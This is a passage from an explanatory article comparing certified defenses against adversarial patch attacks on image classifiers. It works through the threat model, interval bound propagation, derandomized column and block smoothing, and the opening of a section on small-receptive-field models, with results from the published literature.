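# Certified defenses against adversarial patches: ablation, small receptive fields, masking and interval bounds compared

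## What does a patch certificate promise?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with pixels of their choosing to change the output of an image classifier. A classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. The rest of the picture is unchanged, and a person would still recognise what it shows. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the attack in *Adversarial Patch* with a printed sticker. They photographed a banana on a table, and the network VGG16 labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the sticker to the table, the network labelled the new photo "toaster" with 99% confidence.

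A certified defense is a classifier with a mathematical proof, made separately for each image, that no patch of a stated size can defeat it. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, surveyed 17 such defenses, most of them for classification. The defenses differ widely in how they prove robustness and in how much accuracy on unpatched images they give up.

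Papers usually illustrate the danger of patch attacks with a road sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a car driving towards it. This example shows what a patch attack is, but it is a poor guide to how often one would succeed in traffic, because the researchers had trained the classifier themselves, knew its weights, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. Results on commercial cars are much weaker. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four car models, in 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle.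 Two combinations worked every time and 28 had no effect. This seems to be partly because these cars store a sign once they have detected it and keep it until they have driven past, so an attacker has to keep the sign hidden for the whole approach.

### The threat model

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Let x be the clean image, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let p be a grid of the same size that holds a 1 at every pixel inside one bounded region and a 0 everywhere else, and let x″ be any image whatever. The attacked image is then

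x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the region the second term vanishes and x′ equals x; inside it the first term vanishes and the attacker's pixels stand alone. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, state the model this way, and most later work uses the same definition with small changes of notation. The set of all images that the attacker can make from x, over every allowed position and every content, is written A(x).

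In the standard version, the region is a single square that may lie anywhere in the image, including on top of the object. The defender knows an upper limit on its size but not its position. The attacker knows the network's weights and all the details of the defense, can design a new patch for each image, and succeeds by causing any wrong label. Brown and colleagues designed their toaster sticker under tighter constraints, since they wanted one patch that would work in any scene and at any position.

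The set A(x) is finite for digital images but far too large to search, so testing can only sample it. A 5×5 patch fits into a 32×32 image at 28 × 28 = 784 positions. At each position the attacker sets 75 colour values (25 pixels in three channels), and with 256 levels per value there are more than 10^180 possible patches.

### Why researchers turned to proofs

The earliest defenses tried to clean the image before the classifier received it. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) suppressed regions where neighbouring pixels differed sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Hayes's digital watermarking defense masked dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's error was unusually sensitive.

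Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, broke both defenses with an ordinary gradient attack, which repeatedly nudges the patch's pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. On ImageNet with a 42×42 patch, accuracy under an attack that ignored the cleaning step was 78% for local gradient smoothing and 56% for digital watermarking. It fell to 14% and 13% when the attack took that step into account. For local gradient smoothing, they simply included the smoothing in the gradient computation. Digital watermarking's masking step has no usable derivative, so they computed the gradient as though that step left the image unchanged. The attack succeeded even though they allowed patches only in the corners of the image.

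Newer heuristic defenses have the same problem. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defenses for networks that locate objects as well as name them. They found that attacks adapted to a defense could still substantially bypass it, although defenses built on complex or randomised models held up relatively well. Accuracy under one attack does not guarantee accuracy under a stronger one, and Chiang and colleagues set out to provide that guarantee with the first certified patch defense.

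### Recovery, detection and the two accuracies

A recovery certificate proves that the defended model still returns the correct label under any allowed patch. A detection certificate proves that, under any allowed patch, the defended model either returns the correct label or raises an alarm.

Two numbers then describe a defense. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no patch attack of the stated size can defeat the defense. For recovery, writing D for the defended model and y for the true label, the condition on each image is

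D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

The clean image belongs to A(x) because the attacker may fill the region with its original pixels. A model that mislabels a clean image therefore fails the condition for that image, so a model's certified accuracy for recovery cannot exceed its clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against every attacker within the threat model. Suppose a defense has recovery certificates for 600 of 1,000 test images. Those 600 labels stay correct whatever patches the attacker computes and however much the attacker knows, so accuracy under attack is at least 60%. The other 400 images may or may not be vulnerable. The conditions that defenders check are usually sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so some uncertified images may still be classified correctly under every possible patch.

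Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, since every success is a proven failure of the defense. Chiang and colleagues report both bounds for their certified models on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches: clean accuracy was 33.9%, accuracy under a gradient attack was 29.1%, and certified accuracy was 24.9%. Accuracy against the best possible attacker should lie between the last two figures, allowing for sampling error, because they ran the attack on only 400 images. Digital watermarking on the same task scored 59.3% against the uninformed attack and 15.6% against the informed one, so it looked twice as good as the certified model until it was tested with the informed attack, where it did clearly worse.

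### Where the guarantee stops

A certificate for a 5×5 patch also covers smaller patches and any shape that fits inside the square because, as Chiang and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls a square can leave some of its pixels unchanged. It does not cover a 6×6 patch, a second patch elsewhere, or faint noise spread over the whole picture.

These limits apply even to the standard example, the stop-sign attack. It used several stickers, so a single-square certificate applies only if one square of the certified size would cover them all. Eykholt and colleagues also attacked a microwave oven with one sticker, which fits the model better, and their target network labelled the oven "phone" in 90% of the test positions. A sticker that fills 2% of the image fills about 8% when the camera has halved its distance, so it could exceed the certified size as a car approaches the sign. Xiang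 and colleagues list both multiple patches and growing patches among the open problems in their survey.

Defenders compute certified accuracy on clean test images whose true labels they know. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) explicitly describes this result as an estimate of how robust the defense will be in use, and does not aim to guarantee the label of each image a deployed system receives. Such a system has no clean copy to check, only a single image that someone may already have patched.

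The certification can sometimes be run on the received image x′ instead. If x′ differs from the unknown clean image x only inside one region, then x is also a patched version of x′. A proof that the defense returns the same label for every patched version of x′ therefore also covers x, so the defense gives x′ the label it would have given x. That label can still be wrong if the model misclassifies the clean image. Defenses that vote over partial views of the image allow this check, but usually have lower clean accuracy.

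Defenses that mask parts of the image usually check that every masked copy of the received image gets the same label as the unmasked image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that an image must fail this check if a patch has changed its label and the clean original passes. One of the masks hides the whole patch, so that masked copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean original and gets the original label, which differs from the label of the unmasked attacked image. Their own defense applies different numbers of masks to images that appear clean and images that appear patched. On ImageNet with a patch size of 16 pixels, it reaches a certified accuracy of 35.1% on attacked images, in a setting where the earlier masking defense PatchCURE certifies none. The guarantee assumes that each input is either clean or carries a single patch.

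### The standard patch sizes

Nearly all published comparisons use the labelled image datasets CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. A few patch sizes have become standard.

| Dataset and image size | Patch | Pixels in patch / image | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 2×2 | 4 / 1,024 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 5×5 | 25 / 1,024 | 2.4% |
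| ImageNet, 224×224 | 32×32 | 1,024 / 50,176 | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, 299×299 | 42×42 | 1,764 / 89,401 | 2.0% |

The 2% figure comes from the attack literature. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) showed that visible noise on up to 2% of the pixels, none of them on the main object, could fool the Inception v3 network with very high success rates. Inception v3 takes images of 299×299 pixels, and the 42×42 square in *Local Gradients Smoothing* covers about 2% of that. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) kept the same square for its ImageNet certificates to allow comparison with the earlier defenses. Many other networks take images of 224×224 pixels, where a 32×32 square also covers about 2%.

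For several kinds of certificate, a patch's width matters more than its area. A square patch that covers 2% of a square image is about a seventh as wide as the image. If a 32×32 image is divided into overlapping vertical strips four pixels wide, with one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge, a 5×5 patch covers 2.4% of the pixels but touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 strips, or a quarter of them.

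### What the four approaches have in common

In an ordinary image network, even a small patch can affect most of the final features. PatchGuard notes that each of these features in ResNet-50, a widely used network, depends on a window of 483×483 pixels, which is larger than the whole input image. Nothing in such a design limits the damage a patch can do. All four main approaches to certification bound how much of the computation the patch can reach, then show that the rest determines the answer, whatever happens in the part it reaches.

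Suppose a classifier labels each of the 32 strips separately and the most common label wins. If 26 strips vote for the correct label and 6 for the runner-up, a patch that touches 8 strips can move at most 8 votes from one to the other, leaving 18 against 14. The correct label still wins because its lead of 20 votes is more than twice the 8 votes the patch can change. This holds for any patch that touches 8 strips, so no individual patch needs to be tested.

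Each approach bounds the patch's influence at a different place. Interval bound propagation bounds the values inside the network by letting every pixel in the patch range from 0 to 1 and computing how much each layer's outputs can change. Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing bounds the number of ablated views (copies of the image in which all but one strip or block is blank) that include any of the patch. Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert bound the number of local features whose receptive field, the region of the input image that can influence them, overlaps the patch. PatchCleanser limits the patch's influence at the input image, using a set of masks of which at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it lies.

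## How does interval bound propagation certify, and why did it stay with small models?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound on every value inside a network. Researchers first developed it for attacks that change every pixel slightly, and Chiang and colleagues adapted it to patches. Their defended model is an ordinary neural network that classifies an image in a single pass. The defender uses the bounds only to train the network and to compute its recovery certificate.

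### From pixel intervals to a certificate

We first assume that the patch has one known position. A pixel inside it may take any value, so it gets the interval [0, 1], while a pixel outside keeps its exact value, which is an interval of width zero. We describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. A pixel in the patch has μ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, and any other pixel has μ equal to its value and r = 0.

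Most layers of an image classifier, including convolutional layers, are affine: they multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights W and add a constant vector b. The intervals of such a layer's outputs have

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. The signs drop out of the radius because the attacker can push each input in whichever direction moves the output further. After an affine layer there is usually a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Its output never falls when its input rises, so the defender simply applies it to both ends of the interval: [−0.4, 1.2] becomes [0, 1.2].

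The last layer gives an interval for the score of each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. If the lower bound on the true class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no patch at this position can change the answer.

Take an image of two pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.6, and a patch that covers one of them. The network has a single affine layer, which computes a score for the true class A and a score for the wrong class B:

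A = 2x₁ + x₂

B = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

On the clean image, A scores 2.2 and B scores 0.7. With the patch on x₂, the interval for A has centre 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 and radius 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The other intervals are calculated the same way.

| Patched pixel | Score of A | Score of B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | [1.6, 2.6] | [0.3, 1.3] | [0.3, 2.3] |
| x₁ | [0.6, 2.6] | [−0.1, 0.9] | [0.7, 1.7] |

A patch on x₂ cannot succeed, because A scores at least 1.6 and B at most 1.3. With the patch on x₁ the test fails, because A could score as little as 0.6 and B as much as 0.9. But A scores 0.6 only if the attacker sets x₁ to 0, and B scores 0.9 only if the attacker sets it to 1, so no single patch produces both. Chiang and colleagues avoid this error in the last layer by subtracting one class's weights from the other's before they compute the bounds. Here the difference A − B is x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5, which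 is at least 0.7 for every patch on x₁. Both positions now pass, so the image is certified.

### Why every position needs its own pass

One pass through the network covers one patch position, but the attacker may choose any position, so the defender repeats the calculation for each one. If any pass fails, the image gets no certificate. An n×n patch fits into an m×m image at (m − n + 1)² positions, so a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 takes 784 passes per image. Giving every pixel the interval [0, 1] in a single pass would not help, because those intervals describe an attacker who can repaint the whole image.

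### Why the bounds loosen with depth

In the example, A and B took their worst values from two different patches. The same kind of error occurs in the hidden layers, where the subtraction in the last layer does not remove it. Suppose two hidden units both copy the same patched pixel, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives each copy the interval [0, 1] and therefore gives the difference the interval [−1, 1]. IBP then uses this overly wide interval to compute bounds for later layers, where it adds further errors.

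Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out how fast the errors grow. For two consecutive affine layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the true radius of the output is |W₂W₁|r. IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r, which can be larger because taking absolute values first prevents contributions of opposite sign from cancelling. If the weights are random, as they are before training, and the hidden layer has 500 units, the true interval is on average about 5.6% as wide as the computed one. With six such layers, the figure is at most 0.02%. The researchers measured the same exponential decline with depth in untrained ReLU networks.

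With bounds this loose, the intervals of different classes will nearly always overlap, so the defender has to train the network specifically to be certifiable. Chiang and colleagues replace the scores in the usual training loss with worst-case margins, the lower bounds on the true class's lead over each other class. Training then adjusts the weights until the network also classifies correctly in the worst case. Starting with the full intervals makes training unstable, so they begin with intervals of width zero and widen them over the first 121 of 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images.

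IBP gives exact bounds for two affine layers only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. Training for the certificate pushes the weights towards this condition, which severely restricts what the network can compute. Mao and colleagues measured the effect on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, under faint noise of up to 8/255 on every pixel. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images but no bounds, gave a clean accuracy of 69.3%, and the true intervals were 0.7% as wide as the computed ones. With IBP training, the ratio rose to 97.7% and clean accuracy fell to 42.2%. They did not test patches, but a patch changes only the input intervals, not the rules for propagating them through the layers.

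### Training on fewer positions

Computing the worst-case margins exactly takes 784 passes each time a training image is used. Chiang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce this number. None of them weakens the certificates, because the defender still checks every position when certifying a test image. However, a network trained on too few positions fails this check more often.

*Random-patch training* uses a few positions drawn at random. *Guided-patch training* uses the few positions that matter for the loss. Each class has one worst position, so ten classes have at most ten. A second network, a U-Net, predicts the margins for all positions from the image. The method then draws one position per class, favouring those with low predicted margins, and corrects the U-Net with the margins that IBP computes there. The third method, *bound pooling*, merges the intervals of neighbouring positions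 after an early layer by keeping the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, so they need only one pass through the remaining layers. The merged intervals are wider. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, pooling blocks of 4×4 positions cut training time by only about a quarter, and certified accuracy fell from 25.0% to 20.6%.

The next table gives averages over three small networks for the same patch size.

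| Positions used in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 33.5% | 22.0% |
| 1 random | 43.6% | 6.1% |
| 5 random | 39.0% | 14.6% |
| 10 random | 38.8% | 18.6% |
| 10 guided | 37.9% | 18.8% |

Ten positions recover most of the certified accuracy, and choosing them with the U-Net is barely better than choosing them at random here. The U-Net helped more on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, where certified accuracy against 5×5 patches was 53.1% with the U-Net and 49.6% with random choice.

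The main benefit of random positions was that they made it practical to train a larger network. With 20 random positions, the researchers trained one with five convolutional layers and 17 million parameters. Training it with all positions would have taken about 15 days. The network reached 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy, the best result in the paper for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10.

### Other shapes and scattered pixels

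Real stickers are not always square, so Chiang and colleagues took their large networks trained against squares and computed new certificates for other 25-pixel shapes. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy barely changed: 30.3% for squares, 30.1% for diamonds, 30.7% for parallelograms and 29.0% for straight lines. It fell to 25.1% for the worst of several rectangles, some of which had slightly more pixels than the square. The researchers call this transfer surprisingly good. On MNIST, transfer to long thin shapes was much weaker, and certified accuracy dropped from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines. Only the training transfers, since each figure rests on a separate proof for that shape.

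"Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches" also reports preliminary results for sparse attacks, in which the attacker may change any k pixels, adjacent or not. Each pixel value can change by at most 1, so k pixels can shift a unit in the first layer by at most the sum of its k largest weights, ignoring signs. That sum becomes the unit's radius, and the usual IBP rules apply from the second layer on. One pass then covers every choice of k pixels, so IBP does not have to check positions separately. The resulting bound is looser because it assumes the worst k pixels for each unit separately, while a real attacker must choose one set for all units.

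This affects small convolutional filters most. A 3×3 filter covers nine pixels, so an attacker with four pixels could control almost half of its input. The researchers enlarged the first filters to 11×11 for CIFAR-10, but a fully connected network still did better, certifying 25.6% of images against 13.8% for k = 10. On MNIST, the fully connected network certified 90.8% for k = 4, close to the 91.5% for a 2×2 patch, although the sparse attacker is far stronger. Compared with random ablation, an earlier method that classifies many copies of the image with only a few random pixels left in each, IBP was well ahead on MNIST for k = 10 but well behind on CIFAR-10, where random ablation certified 45.0% with a larger network.

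### Why it did not reach ImageNet

Chiang and colleagues write that their defense "is unlikely to scale to ImageNet" in its current form. Levine and Feizi quote this remark to motivate their own approach, which trains faster and certifies more CIFAR-10 images. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues object that Chiang's defense takes a lot of computation to train and does not scale to large models or high-resolution images.

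Interval bound propagation is hard to scale partly because larger images have more patch positions. A 32×32 patch fits into a 224×224 image at 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, almost 48 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 case, and each pass runs through a bigger network. Training can use a random sample of positions, but certification still has to cover all of them.

The looseness of the bounds is probably the more serious obstacle, because faster hardware does not fix it. The large CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of around 89%, presumably with ordinary training, but this fell by over 40 percentage points when it was trained for 5×5 patches. Adding layers does not recover the lost accuracy. When Mao and colleagues used IBP to train networks of 3 to 13 layers against faint noise, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then declined. Wider networks helped only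 a little. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, their widest IBP-trained network reached 25.4% clean accuracy and 19.9% certified accuracy for noise of just 1/255.

According to *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, methods of this family were also limited to a few types of network until very recently, and only recent work has extended them to activation functions other than ReLU.

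### Later work on bound propagation

Later research has not changed this situation for patches. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation needed to check all patch positions. It replaced intervals with zonotopes, shapes that preserve some of the relations between units, and shared work between the proofs for different positions. The method first proves that every point in a box of values at an early layer leads to the right answer. For each patch position, it then computes the possible values only up to that layer. If they lie inside the box, the proof for that position is complete.

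The speed-up was 1.2 to 2 times for 2×2 patches. The networks were fully connected, with seven or nine layers, and the method verified 29% and 28% of 100 CIFAR-10 images. Chiang and colleagues had certified 51.9% for the same patch size with their large convolutional network, so the tighter shapes did not make up for the weaker networks.

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, avoid listing every patch position. They divide the image into fixed groups of four pixels and use an optimiser to search over the choice of group and the change to its pixels together. To keep the problem tractable, they also let the attacker spread the permitted change over several groups, which can only make the proof harder. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the method verified 91% of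 100 images against one chosen wrong class. But their attacker is much weaker than the standard one, because the groups do not overlap and the total change within a group is at most 0.1. They leave high-resolution images and modern architectures to future work.

Other recent papers, such as *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) and *FocusBranch* (2026), extend bound propagation to sparse attacks. Both bound each unit by linear functions of its inputs, whereas IBP uses two constants, so they preserve more of the relations between units. A proof against any 25 altered pixels would also cover every 5×5 patch, but the network would have to withstand far more attacks than a patch certificate requires. IBP is still widely used to train networks against faint noise, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the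 core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training.

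## How does derandomized smoothing turn ablated views into a certificate?

The proof in derandomized smoothing uses only the number of votes for each label and the number of ablated views that the patch can touch. Because it does not depend on what happens inside the base classifier, the network that labels those views, it avoids the loose bounds of interval bound propagation.

### Voting on random pixels

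*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) proposed an earlier version of this vote, called randomized ablation, to defend against sparse attacks, which can change any ρ pixels. The defender keeps k random pixels of the image, replaces the others with a null value, and has the base classifier label the result. The defender repeats this thousands of times with new random pixels and outputs the most common label.

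The base classifier has to tell a null pixel from a black one, so the method stores each colour value v as the pair (v, 1 − v). Black is then (0, 1), white is (1, 0), and the null value is (0, 0). Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) later found in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that plain zeros worked just as well for patches.

If a view contains none of the attacked pixels, it is the same for the clean and the attacked image, and so is its label. In an image of d pixels, a random view contains at least one attacked pixel with probability

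Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. The attacker can therefore raise or lower any label's share of the votes by at most Δ. A label that wins more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes on the clean image keeps its majority under every attack.

An m×m patch is a sparse attack on m² pixels, so this certificate also covers patches, but poorly. Randomized ablation could certify half of the CIFAR-10 images against changes to at most 7 pixels, and a 5×5 patch has 25. When Levine and Feizi applied the method to 5×5 patches in 2020, it certified 13.3% of images when each ablated view retained 25 pixels, and none when each retained 50 or more.

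With k = 25 retained pixels, the formula gives Δ of about 0.47, so the winning label needs about 97% of the votes. But the base classifier labelled only 57.7% of these views correctly. Retaining more pixels would make it more accurate, but from k = 28 on, Δ is above 0.5 and no image can be certified, even if all its views agree.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attributes the method's limited value against patches to this loose guarantee. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) reports that Jia and colleagues have since derived a tighter guarantee using a more complicated analysis. But even a tighter certificate of this kind has to cover scattered pixels as well as patches.

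### Keeping the retained pixels together

Derandomized smoothing makes use of the fact that a patch's pixels are adjacent. Levine and Feizi illustrate the benefit with an 8×8 image and a 3×3 patch. Since 55 of the 64 pixels lie outside the patch, four random pixels include at least one patch pixel with probability

1 − C(55, 4) / C(64, 4) ≈ 0.463.

A single 2×2 block also retains four pixels, but it overlaps the patch at only 16 of its 64 possible positions, a probability of 0.25. This is lower than the probability for four scattered pixels because adjacent pixels tend to hit or miss the patch together.

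In *block smoothing*, each view keeps one square of s×s pixels. In *column smoothing*, each view keeps one vertical band, s pixels wide and as tall as the image. Blocks and columns wrap around at the edges, so an image h pixels tall and w pixels wide has h×w block views or w column views, one for each starting position.

A patch covering pixel columns i to i + m − 1 overlaps a retained band covering columns j to j + s − 1 when j is between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1, inclusive. The patch therefore touches m + s − 1 bands. For blocks, the same condition also applies vertically, so a patch touches (m + s − 1)² blocks, or (3 + 2 − 1)² = 16 in the 8×8 example. Because the views wrap round, the count is the same wherever the patch lies.

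On CIFAR-10, a column of width 4 retains 128 pixels, and a 5×5 patch touches 8 of the 32 columns, or 25%. Randomized ablation could retain only 11 pixels per view with the same chance of including part of the patch.

### How large a lead the label needs

Let n_c(x) be the number of views of image x that vote for class c. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in the list of classes wins. Column smoothing certifies the label c if, for every other class c′,

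n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 2(m + s − 1) + t

where t is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list and 0 if it comes after. For block smoothing, (m + s − 1)² takes the place of (m + s − 1).

A view that the patch does not touch is identical in the clean and attacked images, so its vote stays the same. Only the m + s − 1 touched views can change. In the worst case, all of them voted for c on the clean image, and the attacker turns them all into votes for the same rival. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two, because c loses one vote and the rival gains one, which explains the factor of 2. If the lead was at least twice the number of touched views, c is still level or ahead after the attack, and the extra vote t rules out a tie that c would lose. The argument works for any base classifier that always gives the same label to the same view.

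For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10 and columns of width 4, the label needs a lead of 16 votes. Suppose 24 of the 32 views vote for "cat" and 8 for "dog". The attacker may be able to force a 16–16 tie, so the image is certified only if "cat" comes before "dog" in the list of classes. With a vote of 23 to 9, the image is not certified regardless of the order, since the attacker might change the vote to 15 to 17.

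For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used images 299 pixels wide, 42×42 patches and columns of width 25. A patch this size touches 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 columns, so the lead must be at least 132 votes. If each view produces one vote and only two classes receive votes, the leading class needs at least 216 of the 299 votes, or 72%.

A wider column gives the base classifier more of the image, but the patch also touches more columns. The next table gives results for 5×5 patches on 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, with one vote per view.

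| Column width | Columns touched | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 32 | 10 | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 of 32 | 16 | 83.7% | 57.4% |
| 8 | 12 of 32 | 24 | 90.3% | 53.0% |
| 11 | 15 of 32 | 30 | 92.2% | 45.9% |

At width 11, an image passes only if at least 31 of its 32 views agree on the right label, and almost half of the images still do. No image could pass at width 13, because the patch would touch 17 columns.

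The defender can count the votes without knowing the patch size. The lead then determines the largest patch size against which the label is certified. With columns of width 4, a unanimous vote covers patches of up to 13×13 pixels if the leader wins ties, and up to 12×12 if it does not. The best column width also did not seem to depend on the patch size, so one trained model can be used for many sizes.

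The rule is cautious because it assumes that every touched view voted for the leader. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tighter rule that checks each patch position separately and accounts for the untouched views' votes.

### Counting all the views instead of sampling

Randomized ablation has too many possible views to evaluate them all, so it samples them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to retain 45 of them. Column smoothing has only 32 views on CIFAR-10, so the defender can run the base classifier on all of them and count the votes exactly, which is why the method is called "derandomized". This takes 32 passes through the network, compared with at least 10,000 for randomized ablation, and the certificate holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

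To measure how exact counting affects accuracy, Levine and Feizi also ran column smoothing with random samples of columns, using 1,000 samples to pick the label and 10,000 to estimate its share of the votes. The best sampled version certified 50.38% of the CIFAR-10 validation images and the best exact version certified 58.08%, but the two also differ in column width and voting rule. When both used columns of width 4 and one vote per view, the sampled version certified 49.56% and the exact version 57.36%, so the gap of almost eight percentage points comes from exact counting.

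Sampling noise can account for very little of that gap. With 10,000 samples, the lower confidence limit for a share of around 75% is less than one percentage point below the observed share, while one column out of 32 is about three points. Most of the gap probably comes from the sampled version's stricter rule. Estimating the shares of all classes at once adds error for each class, so the sampled version estimates only the leading class's share and assumes that all the other votes belong to a single other class. The leading class then needs more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes, here more than 24 out of 32.

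Exact counts also show how the other votes are distributed. An image with 22 votes for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 5 for "deer" fails the sampled rule because 22 is less than 24, but it passes the exact rule with a lead of 17.

Exact methods do not always certify more than sampled ones. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, tested a deterministic variant of randomized ablation against sparse attacks in general. The deterministic variant ran much faster than the sampled version but performed somewhat worse. Column smoothing has an advantage because its full set of views is already small.

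### Letting views abstain

For each view, the base classifier gives every class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. In the simplest version, each view casts one vote, for the class with the highest score. Levine and Feizi also tried giving a vote to every class whose score reaches a threshold θ. With θ = 0.3, a view can vote for up to three classes, and it abstains if no class reaches the threshold. The certificate remains valid because each view still adds 0 or 1 to each class's count, so a patch cannot change any count by more than the number of views it touches.

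On MNIST, with 5×5 patches and columns of width 2, a threshold of 0.3 raised certified accuracy from 19.2% to 53.2%. Many strips of a digit image are entirely black, and a base classifier that must name a digit for them will often be wrong. Suppose 16 of the 28 strips show part of a 7 and vote for it, while the 12 black strips all vote for 1. The 7 then leads by only 4 votes, but certification needs a lead of 12 because the patch touches 6 strips. If the black strips abstain, the lead is 16 and the prediction is certified.

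On CIFAR-10, the threshold raised certified accuracy by less than one percentage point, possibly because a strip of a photograph nearly always contains some information. Voting for several classes is intended for datasets with many classes, where the correct class may often rank second or third. It is unclear whether this helps on ImageNet, because the researchers tested four thresholds there but did not report results for one vote per view.

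The scores also help in attacking the defense. The vote count has no usable gradient because a tiny change to a pixel usually changes no votes. The researchers therefore attacked the average of the scores over all views, with 80 random starts per image and 150 steps per start. On 500 CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy stayed above the certified lower bound, as the proof requires. They also tried faint noise over the whole image, for which column smoothing gives no guarantee because the noise reaches every view. Under this attack, the defense was less accurate than an undefended network, but not dramatically.

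### Why columns do better than blocks

At the best settings for 5×5 patches, column smoothing certified more validation images than block smoothing on both MNIST (53.2% against 44.0%) and CIFAR-10 (58.1% against 56.1%). The number of views the patch touches does not explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, the best column width was 4 and the best block size was 12×12, and in both cases the patch touches exactly a quarter of the views. A block view also retains slightly more pixels than a column view, 144 against 128.

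Levine and Feizi attribute the advantage of columns to the base classifier, which labelled single columns much more accurately than single blocks of similar area on MNIST. They speculate that this may be because a column takes in more varied parts of the image than a block. Their other MNIST results give this idea limited support. A horizontal row also crosses the whole image, yet row smoothing certified only 45.3%. Views with two separate 4×4 blocks certified 43.4%, slightly less than the best single block.

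Columns also did better on ImageNet, where Salman and colleagues used vision transformers as base classifiers. They tried several block sizes and reduced the number of views by leaving gaps between the starting positions. With the largest model, block smoothing still certified up to five percentage points fewer images than column smoothing. Blocks of 75×75 pixels did no better than columns even with all 50,176 positions included, so the gaps were not the cause. A 32×32 patch touches about 22% of these blocks, the same share as for columns 19 pixels wide, although each block retains about a third more pixels than a column.

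## How do small receptive fields and bag-of-features models certify?

Derandomized smoothing runs its base classifier once for every view of the image, but Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert cover all the local regions in a single pass through one convolutional neural network (CNN), a network that slides small filters over its input. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) trace such defenses to two principles: the features must have small receptive fields, so that a patch can corrupt only a few of them, and the rule that combines the features must limit how much those few can affect the result.

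### Why a small patch defeats an ordinary CNN

ResNet-50 turns an image into a grid of features, each a list of numbers describing the area around one point. The receptive fields are 483 pixels wide, and their centres are 32 pixels apart according to the documentation of the *receptive field* software library. A 224×224 image therefore gives a 7×7 grid, and a patch anywhere in the image can influence all 49 features.

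The network then averages the 49 features and multiplies the result by a final layer of weights to get one score per class, called a logit. Both steps are linear, so their order does not matter. Applying the final layer to each feature first gives 49 sets of *local logits*, which average to the same final scores. The local logits show how much evidence each feature contributes to each class.

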